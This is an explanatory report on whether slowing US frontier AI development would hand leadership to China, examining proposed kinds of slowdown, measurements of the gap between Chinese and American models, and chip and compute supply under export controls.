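# Would a US slowdown on frontier AI cede leadership to China? The arguments that it would not, and their evidence

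## The claim and the objection it answers

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building their successors. American politicians and executives who oppose new rules for the industry often argue that anything that slows American developers would hand the lead to China. A smaller group of China specialists, AI governance researchers and safety advocates (who focus mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI) disagrees. They argue that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, largely follow American work, operate under strict rules, and answer to a government wary of systems it cannot control.

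In this debate, a slowdown is any measure that delays the development or release of American frontier AI. These measures range from a duty to report test results to a treaty that halts training, and the two sides often have different ones in mind.

### The objection in its holders' words

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The same month Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that "we have to make sure we move fastest on the technology". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, opens with these remarks and then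 answers them.

None of the three men was a neutral observer. Wang's company held lucrative government contracts, as Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023) noted. They did not all object to the same thing. Altman also asked for regulation at the hearing where he named the peril. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. In April 2023, Schmidt opposed a proposed six-month halt to the development of the most complex systems "because it will simply benefit China". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he did want guardrails, but wanted the industry to write them because he expected a government response to be "clumsy". A year later he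 put the American lead at two or three years, "an eternity" in his world, according to Fortune (2024). His objection therefore does not seem to have depended on a close race.

Altman's position hardened. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he called government approval of models before release "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported. Senator Ted Cruz asked how far behind China was. Altman answered "not a huge amount of time" and said the United States needed regulation that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

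By then the objection was close to official policy. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), traces it through the Trump administration and Congress. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 set "dominance in this global race" as its goal. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Cruz said the way to win was to out-innovate China rather than "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", and lobbyists used the same reasoning to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Democrats share part of the worry. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that a country which falls behind China on AI will "fall behind everywhere", though in 2023 he was drawing up plans to regulate AI.

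The argument that a slowdown would cede the lead to China came back in force in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, cited China against two different measures in a single television interview. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him urging resistance to "some sort of emergency moratorium", and *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) quotes his reason, that "China will overlap us". He also said that if Congress rushed to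 regulate in an emergency session "we will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, though he accepted that AI needed "some guardrails". David Sacks, the co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, challenged the AI executives' sincerity instead of invoking China, telling them that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

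### The 2023 reply

Toner, Xiao and Ding thought the fear of ceding leadership was reasonable in the abstract but overblown. Toner worked at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and Ding studies how technologies spread through economies. They doubted that regulation would slow American innovation at all, and argued that even if it did, China was in no position to surge ahead.

Most of the essay defends that judgement of China. Writing in 2023, the three authors described Chinese language models as imitations that trailed British and American ones by years, and said that publicity had hidden the Chinese models' weakness. They also said that Chinese developers relied on foreign chips. Of the Chinese language models whose hardware they could identify, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and three used Chinese-made ones. They added that a weak economy was pushing start-ups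 abroad, that censorship forced companies to make their chatbots cautious and less useful, and that the state's AI rules added further burdens.

The main causal claim is that Chinese laboratories were "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream", so they would probably slow down too if the leaders did. This goes further than saying that China was behind. A rival that is behind but independent keeps its pace when the leader slows and eventually passes it, which a rival that depends on the leader's work can't count on doing.

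The authors also cited the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. The analogy is weak evidence about China, because past estimates being wrong does not mean current ones are. But it is a good reason to ask for measurements before accepting the alarm.

Toner, Xiao and Ding used these arguments to defend regulation. They wanted Congress to make the core of two existing federal frameworks enforceable, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, and they left open how to handle outside audits, transparency and liability. They did not argue for a pause. Later writers who use the slipstream comparison to defend a halt in training are using it to support a more drastic policy than the one it was meant to defend.

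*Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter post published by Navigating AI Risks the same year, reached a similar conclusion but separated the question of whether regulation is worth having and how it affects innovation from the question of whether the American lead is safe. It argued that the lead was large enough to justify guardrails even if they stifled some innovation. The first step of the Foreign Affairs argument, that good rules need not slow anyone down, doesn't depend on any view of China, but the second step requires evidence about China. That second step matters most for measures whose whole purpose is delay.

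### Five kinds of slowdown

The proposals now in circulation differ in what they stop and for whom.

- Disclosure and testing rules: developers report what they are building, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check the results, while training continues. The transparency and audit bills that CBS News listed in September 2026 are of this kind. Licensing, as Altman proposed it in 2023, begins here but can turn into delay if the agency withholds a licence.
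- Release delay: a company finishes a model and holds it back from the public for longer testing, while development goes on inside. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 after training it.
- Pacing: developers or governments deliberately limit how fast capabilities grow, for instance by capping computing power or the use of AI to do AI research, without stopping development. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 belongs here. As Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reported, he said that pacing does not mean halting training, and he accepted that the size of the lead over China limits how far American companies can slow.
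- A unilateral pause: American developers stop building more capable systems and Chinese developers carry on. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed pausing AI development until federal safety rules exist, with no condition about China in CBS News's account of the bill.
- A mutual pause by treaty: both countries stop, under terms that each can verify. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI risk, told the Associated Press that he hoped for "mutual slowing". Amodei thinks narrow agreements, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses, much easier to reach than a limit on the overall rate of progress, because the reward for breaking such a limit could be enormous.

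Schmidt's April 2023 objection applies to a unilateral pause but not to a treaty that China keeps. It applies to a reporting rule only if complying takes developers a lot of time.

### Four premises and what each could support

The case that a slowdown would not cede leadership rests on four claims about China, which its defenders tend to run together.

One argument is that China is short of compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train models and run them for customers. The shortage is partly due to export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines. These controls had a large gap in 2023. Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out that Chinese groups could still legally rent the restricted chips from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

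If the chip shortage is severe and lasting, it limits how fast China can advance, whatever rules the US adopts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes roughly this point, saying that American companies' capital and computing power give them an advantage "regardless of what regulations emerge". This is good support for testing rules and a delay of limited length, but weaker support for a cap on compute, which would leave part of the American advantage unused for as long as it lasted. The shortage can't justify an indefinite pause on its own, because it slows China without stopping it.

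The slipstream comparison also assumes that Chinese developers are following US ones. They can do so by reading published research, hiring staff, stealing secrets, or using distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's ability without repeating all the work behind it. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

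This premise fits release delay best. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model at scale, so a delay closes one of the channels through which Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, while the American laboratories keep working. The premise fits a unilateral pause less well, because the models and papers already published would remain public, and Chinese laboratories could keep learning from them until they had nearly caught up. Dependence on American work is therefore a reason to doubt that China would overtake, but the gap (how many months ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do now) could still shrink. Arbel and Tokson add a complication. They argue that after OpenAI showed in 2024 that models could improve by reasoning at length before answering, the contest moved towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could invent as well as follow.

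China already has binding AI rules, which directly answers Schmidt's 2021 remark. The other implications depend on what those rules do. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought them heavy enough to hold Chinese companies back, while the Carnegie Endowment credits China's way of governing with sustaining innovation under regulation. Both readings support disclosure and testing rules in the United States. If regulation slows Chinese developers, American developers can accept some too without losing ground, and if it doesn't, American rules need not hold developers back either. But this doesn't strengthen the case for a unilateral pause, because a country can regulate chatbots strictly and still train the most powerful models it can. China's rules may also become more or less strict. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese policy as swinging between control and growth according to how the leadership sees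 the country's technological and economic position, and an American slowdown could change that view.

The last premise is that Chinese leaders distrust AI systems that behave unreliably and would not rush into an opening left by the United States. Navigating AI Risks quoted the journalist Ezra Klein, who wrote that China "seems perfectly willing to cripple the development of general A.I." in favour of systems that serve the state more dependably. If that is right, this premise supports a mutual pause more than the other three do, because a treaty needs a partner with its own reasons to keep it. But a government that censors chatbots for fear they will discuss Tiananmen Square may not worry about a capable system escaping human control, and only that worry would give it a reason to stop training. Some observers expected recklessness instead. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023),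 published within days of the Foreign Affairs essay, compared the danger to Chernobyl, where "authoritarian crisis bungling" made a failure of basic safety worse.

These premises also depend on one another. A shortage of chips is one reason to copy instead of experimenting, so relaxing export controls would weaken two of the premises.

### What there is to lose

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, says no government or company in the race has a clear idea of what winning would mean. People use "leadership" in at least three senses.

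Altman's answer to Cruz was about having the best models. According to another article in Foreign Affairs, compute is the most significant American advantage, ahead of models, and US firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute while Chinese firms control about ten per cent. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in 2025 that the deciding factor would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", according to Tech Policy Press.

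A slowdown can protect one of these and damage another. Suppose American companies hold each new model back for six months of testing. Their best models would stay ahead inside the laboratory and their data centres would stay as large, but customers abroad would have six more months to settle on something else. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kumari cites a figure of 41 per cent for their share of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which is more than the American share. Even if Chinese developers follow American ones, they could still win these customers, because a cheap model a few months behind the best is good enough for many buyers. Not all the evidence on adoption favours China. Ding argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that the country is poor at spreading new technology through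 its economy, pointing to its limited uptake of earlier information technologies.

How much a temporary loss of the lead would matter depends on whether leads compound. The strongest argument that they do is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so the first country to get there pulls steadily away. In that case even a short delay at the wrong moment could be decisive. Arbel and Tokson instead expect hardware and electricity limits to cause diminishing returns, and think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems entered the same cycle. They propose defining American leadership as having AI that is more useful, reliable and safe as well as more capable, which would make testing part of leading. That definition is unlikely to satisfy Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said "speed wins" when discussing military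 AI.

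## Measurements of how far Chinese models are behind

Most people in the debate over an American slowdown agree that Chinese models are behind, but disagree about how far. In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford University's annual AI Index suggested that Chinese developers had largely erased it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Estimates can differ this much because evaluators use different tests and report the results in different units.

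### How Epoch AI computes a gap in months

Many of the figures that people cite come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. No single test covers everything a model can do, so Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It does this with item response theory, a method from the statistics of exams. The method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit the record of which students answered which questions correctly. Epoch applies it with models in place of students.

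In the simplest version of the theory, the chance p that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and the chance rises as the model improves. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Epoch also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which measures how well the benchmark separates models of similar ability.

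To turn scores into time, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap is the time since then. These are some of the scores that Epoch AI published with data up to May 2026:

| Model | Developer | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
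| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI (US) | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind (US) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI (US) | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The best American models had scored about 150 until Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 151.6 on 18 November 2025, so the gap was five months when Kimi K2.6 came out.

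The gap then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. It will be smaller when measured just after a Chinese release than just before the next one, so averages are more informative than single measurements.

### Why the gap differs from the time China needs to catch up

Epoch's figure measures the time since American models reached the present Chinese level. scaling01 contrasts it with a forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will need to reach the present American level. The two gaps are equal only if Chinese developers make that progress as fast as American developers did.

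With Epoch's scores, the forward-looking figure depends on how the pace of Chinese progress is measured. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's models had gained six points in the previous five and a half months, and at that pace the company would need about seven more months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score. But Alibaba, another Chinese developer, had already scored 145.8 in July 2025. Measured from that score, Chinese progress was slower, and closing the same gap would take about a year.

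scaling01 made a fuller estimate for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward-looking measure. The blogger then asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April 2026. Moonshot's own trend gave a wait of about eight and a half months from that launch, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole gave eleven.

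The difference between the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps matters for Amodei's point that the American lead limits how far American companies can slow down, a point Qian discusses in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. People usually measure that lead by the backward-looking gap. But if American developers stopped altogether, the time China needed to catch up would be the forward-looking gap, which is longer on these estimates. It would be longer still if Chinese developers advanced more slowly without new American models to follow.

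### Results from Epoch and two government institutes

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on Epoch's index by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

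Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. This is close to a comparison of Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But comparing this figure with the earlier one of seven months would exaggerate how much the gap narrowed, because the later study counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag was six months.

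The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within the Commerce Department, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, as did Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and an exam-style method like Epoch's, and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

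GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the gap in cyber abilities alone. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like American models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like one five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

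UK AISI summarises this as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse in the network attack than a seven-month-old American model that had not been among the best at cyber tasks. UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model can stall through poor planning as well as lack of hacking skill.

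### How 2.7 per cent and seven months can both be true

*United States vs China*, a market commentary (Heffernan, 2026), reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The gap is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model had 1,464.

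Under the standard formula for ratings of this kind, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. The lead is also 2.7 per cent of 1,464, but that percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut it to 1.6 per cent without changing any model.

Epoch AI's scores show the same effect. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points, only about five per cent of Kimi's score. Epoch AI calculated that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead equals more than six months of progress at the frontier.

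Arena also differs from Epoch and CAISI in measuring which answers voters prefer. On an everyday request, two models can give equally good answers even if one is much better at long and difficult work. Arena scores therefore indicate reasonably well whether customers would accept a Chinese model, but they are poor evidence of which country is closer to the most powerful systems.

The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measured a record-low gap of six per cent in June 2026, down from nine per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of about three per cent in October. A fall within one series is evidence that Chinese models were gaining on that measure, but converting it into months requires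 knowing how fast the scores rise.

### Kimi K3 and the readings after it

The boldest claims that China had caught up were about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on Arena's test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted him under a headline that put the gap at a couple of weeks.

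The result depended heavily on the choice of tests. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score. More than half of that index's weight goes to short coding problems and to tasks where the model takes a series of actions by itself. On Epoch's index, the same model was about five months behind. The blogger calculated that gap from early results, which gave Kimi K3 a score of 155.5, plus or minus two or three points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no cyber tests and little mathematics.

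The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on cyber tasks only. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29. In a test with 41 flaws in a web browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading American models did so with about 20 of the flaws. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months.

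Later estimates put the lag back above six months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Heffernan attributes the same figure to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that used Epoch's index, so the two estimates are probably not independent. Ahmed (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap could reach nine months.

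### Errors in both directions

Developers can train a model to do well on well-known public tests without making it equally good at other work. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with this:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
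| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The mathematics test is also saturated. The best models all score close to the maximum, so it can no longer separate them. Saturation doesn't explain why DeepSeek was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 34 behind on the private one. The two tests use different tasks, so this doesn't prove tuning, but Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and gives tuning as a plausible reason. Epoch's own index therefore probably understates the gap.

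Models that American companies have not released also make the published gap smaller than the real one. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01. Public comparisons did not include it during those weeks. If a policy of delaying releases made American companies hold finished models back for six months, the published gap would shrink even if their real lead stayed the same, and the policy could appear to have helped China catch up. Chinese developers may hold models back too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume they had nothing better in private.

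Other errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. UK AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also tested the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which measures what the companies have built but overstates what the public can use.

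A narrow set of tasks can make the American lead look larger or smaller than it is. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rested on the browser test alone, and UK AISI warns against using its cyber results to judge other abilities. The errors that hide part of the American lead look larger than those that inflate it. DeepSeek's chosen tests and CAISI's gave estimates of the gap that differed by six months for the same model, whereas UK AISI describes its own underestimate as slight.

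### The 2023 estimate and DeepSeek's R1

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in 2023 that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. Epoch's index can't be used to check whether that was true at the time, because its scores begin in January 2023, and a Chinese model that only matched American work from 2020 would not have registered as three years behind. But the estimate failed as a guide to what followed. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 about a year after the essay appeared and 14 months after GPT-4's release, which is the longest gap Epoch measured.

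Opinion changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known company, released a model called R1. It rivalled the best American models, and DeepSeek said training cost just $6 million. According to 80,000 Hours, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion.

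Share prices are poor evidence about capability, because a cheap model can alarm investors in a chip company without being the best. R1's Arena score was a better reason for the excitement. In February 2025 it was only five points below the top American model's, according to Heffernan. But on Epoch's broader index, the gap never fell below four months from 2023 to 2025. Qian thinks many people in Washington are still living in the "DeepSeek shock" and keep expecting China to catch up, although it remains months behind in evaluations.

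The mistake about the size of the gap matters for policy. With a lead of several years, the US could pause alone for a long time and stay ahead even if Chinese developers kept up their pace. A lead of about six months allows only a short pause, unless Chinese developers would slow down too.

The essay's other judgement, that China was in no position to surge ahead, has been correct so far. Every model that led Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight points below the frontier. In July, scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 was below the 160 that Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored. Chinese models were still behind in the measurements from late 2026. The usual explanations are that a chip shortage holds Chinese developers back and that learning from American models keeps them close.

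## Counts of chips and computing power

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from about 7:1 to about 100:1. Most are compatible because they measure different things. Some compare the chips each country's companies produce. Others compare the computing power each country gains in a year, the total it can use, or only what its leading laboratories can use.

The biggest models train on tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on research rather than on training or running its public models. In 2025 the compute shortage hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to serve customers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that Moonshot publicly acknowledged complaints that its Kimi K2 model was slow, and that DeepSeek had delayed a launch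 to avoid the same problem.

### Where Chinese developers get their chips

Some of the chips come from Chinese companies, especially Huawei. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the Institute for Progress expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against about 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is an advanced Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing the computing power of different chips.

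Limited access to chipmaking machines is one constraint on Huawei. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that is trying to supply Huawei with wafers, must use older machines. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, fewer of SMIC's chips work and they perform worse. China can still buy some of these older machines, which use deep ultraviolet immersion lithography, because no rule restricts their sale to the country as a whole. The Institute for Progress calls them the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips.

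The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. Stockpiles run out, so Huawei's future output depends partly on how fast Chinese memory makers can expand.

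Making enough AI chips is a bigger problem for China than making good ones. Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 but also cost a third as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch also found Chinese chips catching up in memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. Huawei has also used wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The Institute for Progress says Washington is choosing not to enforce rules that would stop TSMC and Samsung from making AI chips for possible Chinese front companies in other countries.

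Chinese companies can also buy some American chips legally. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell them the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as far more powerful than any other AI chip American firms sold to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) explains that his administration reasoned that sales would raise American chipmakers' market share and still preserve the US hardware lead.

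After Washington approved the H200 sales in January, the Chinese government told AI companies to hold off buying in order to protect its own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. The Institute for Progress found that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approvals. In mid-March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the approvals had come and production would restart. Meanwhile, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits, and used them for AI. Companies with enough chips would have had little reason to do that, so the government's advice to hold off is better evidence that it wanted to protect its chip industry than that China had plenty of chips.

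Smuggled chips are much harder to count. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an expert estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. Known cases are smaller. One network, which replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth. When Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The drop suggests that smuggling had been extensive, but some of it may have moved to other routes.

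Finally, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips but let them use those chips in foreign data centres. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to the rented servers over the internet could have taken months. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of the year and 31 per cent a year later. It put about three-quarters of this capacity in Southeast Asia.

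80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027. If both forecasts use the same total and the rented chips are all American, nearly a third of Chinese compute would come from rented chips, a little more than a third from Chinese-owned American chips, and the remaining third from Chinese chips.

Renting and smuggling are hard to tell apart. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on American chips in Thailand. The Institute for Progress describes this as a kind of cloud access that the rules allowed, but Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, describes the chips as banned. The same chips could therefore be counted as rented, as smuggled, or as both.

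In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power abroad. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the new rule brings far more scrutiny to chip sales to foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reported that the rule also covers linked data centres and intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies.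 EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 19 November.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The rule can't remove installed chips, so it only affects operators who want more. Ahmed reported early signs of an effect: Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had allegedly delayed its releases, and Asian data centres had spare capacity. The spare capacity is the stronger sign because it suggests that Chinese tenants had left or stopped expanding.

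### What each ratio compares

Most of the commonly cited ratios come from the Institute for Progress. One of its publications gives the figures for production and national totals. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, covers the chips each country would add in 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports the institute's estimate for leading laboratories.

| US to China | What it compares | Source |
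|---|---|---|
| 50–100 to 1 | Computing power of the AI chips each side produces | Institute for Progress |
| 31 to 1 | Computing power each country would gain in 2026 with no American exports to China and no smuggling | Adamson and colleagues |
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the leading laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | ChinaTalk |
| 10 to 1 | Compute available to each country | Institute for Progress |

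Dividing 6.89 million by Huawei's 160,000 gives a production ratio of 43 to one, and dividing it by 62,000 gives 111 to one, so the 50 to one that 80,000 Hours uses is near the cautious end. The Institute for Progress argues that the advantage shrinks to about ten to one in what each country can actually use, because of approved sales, smuggling, foreign foundries and rental. One large order can noticeably change that ratio. If 750 H200s match 330 newer chips, as reports on the rental rule imply, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made by March had the power of roughly 110,000 newer chips, comparable to Huawei's whole output for the year.

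Adamson and colleagues' estimate of 31 to one is lower than most of the production range, even though it assumes that China imports no chips. This is probably because American companies sell part of their output to other countries, and those chips count as American production but not as American gains. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress put the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 at between 21 and 49 to one, depending on whether it counted Nvidia's newer chips at their speed with eight-bit numbers or their higher speed with four-bit numbers.

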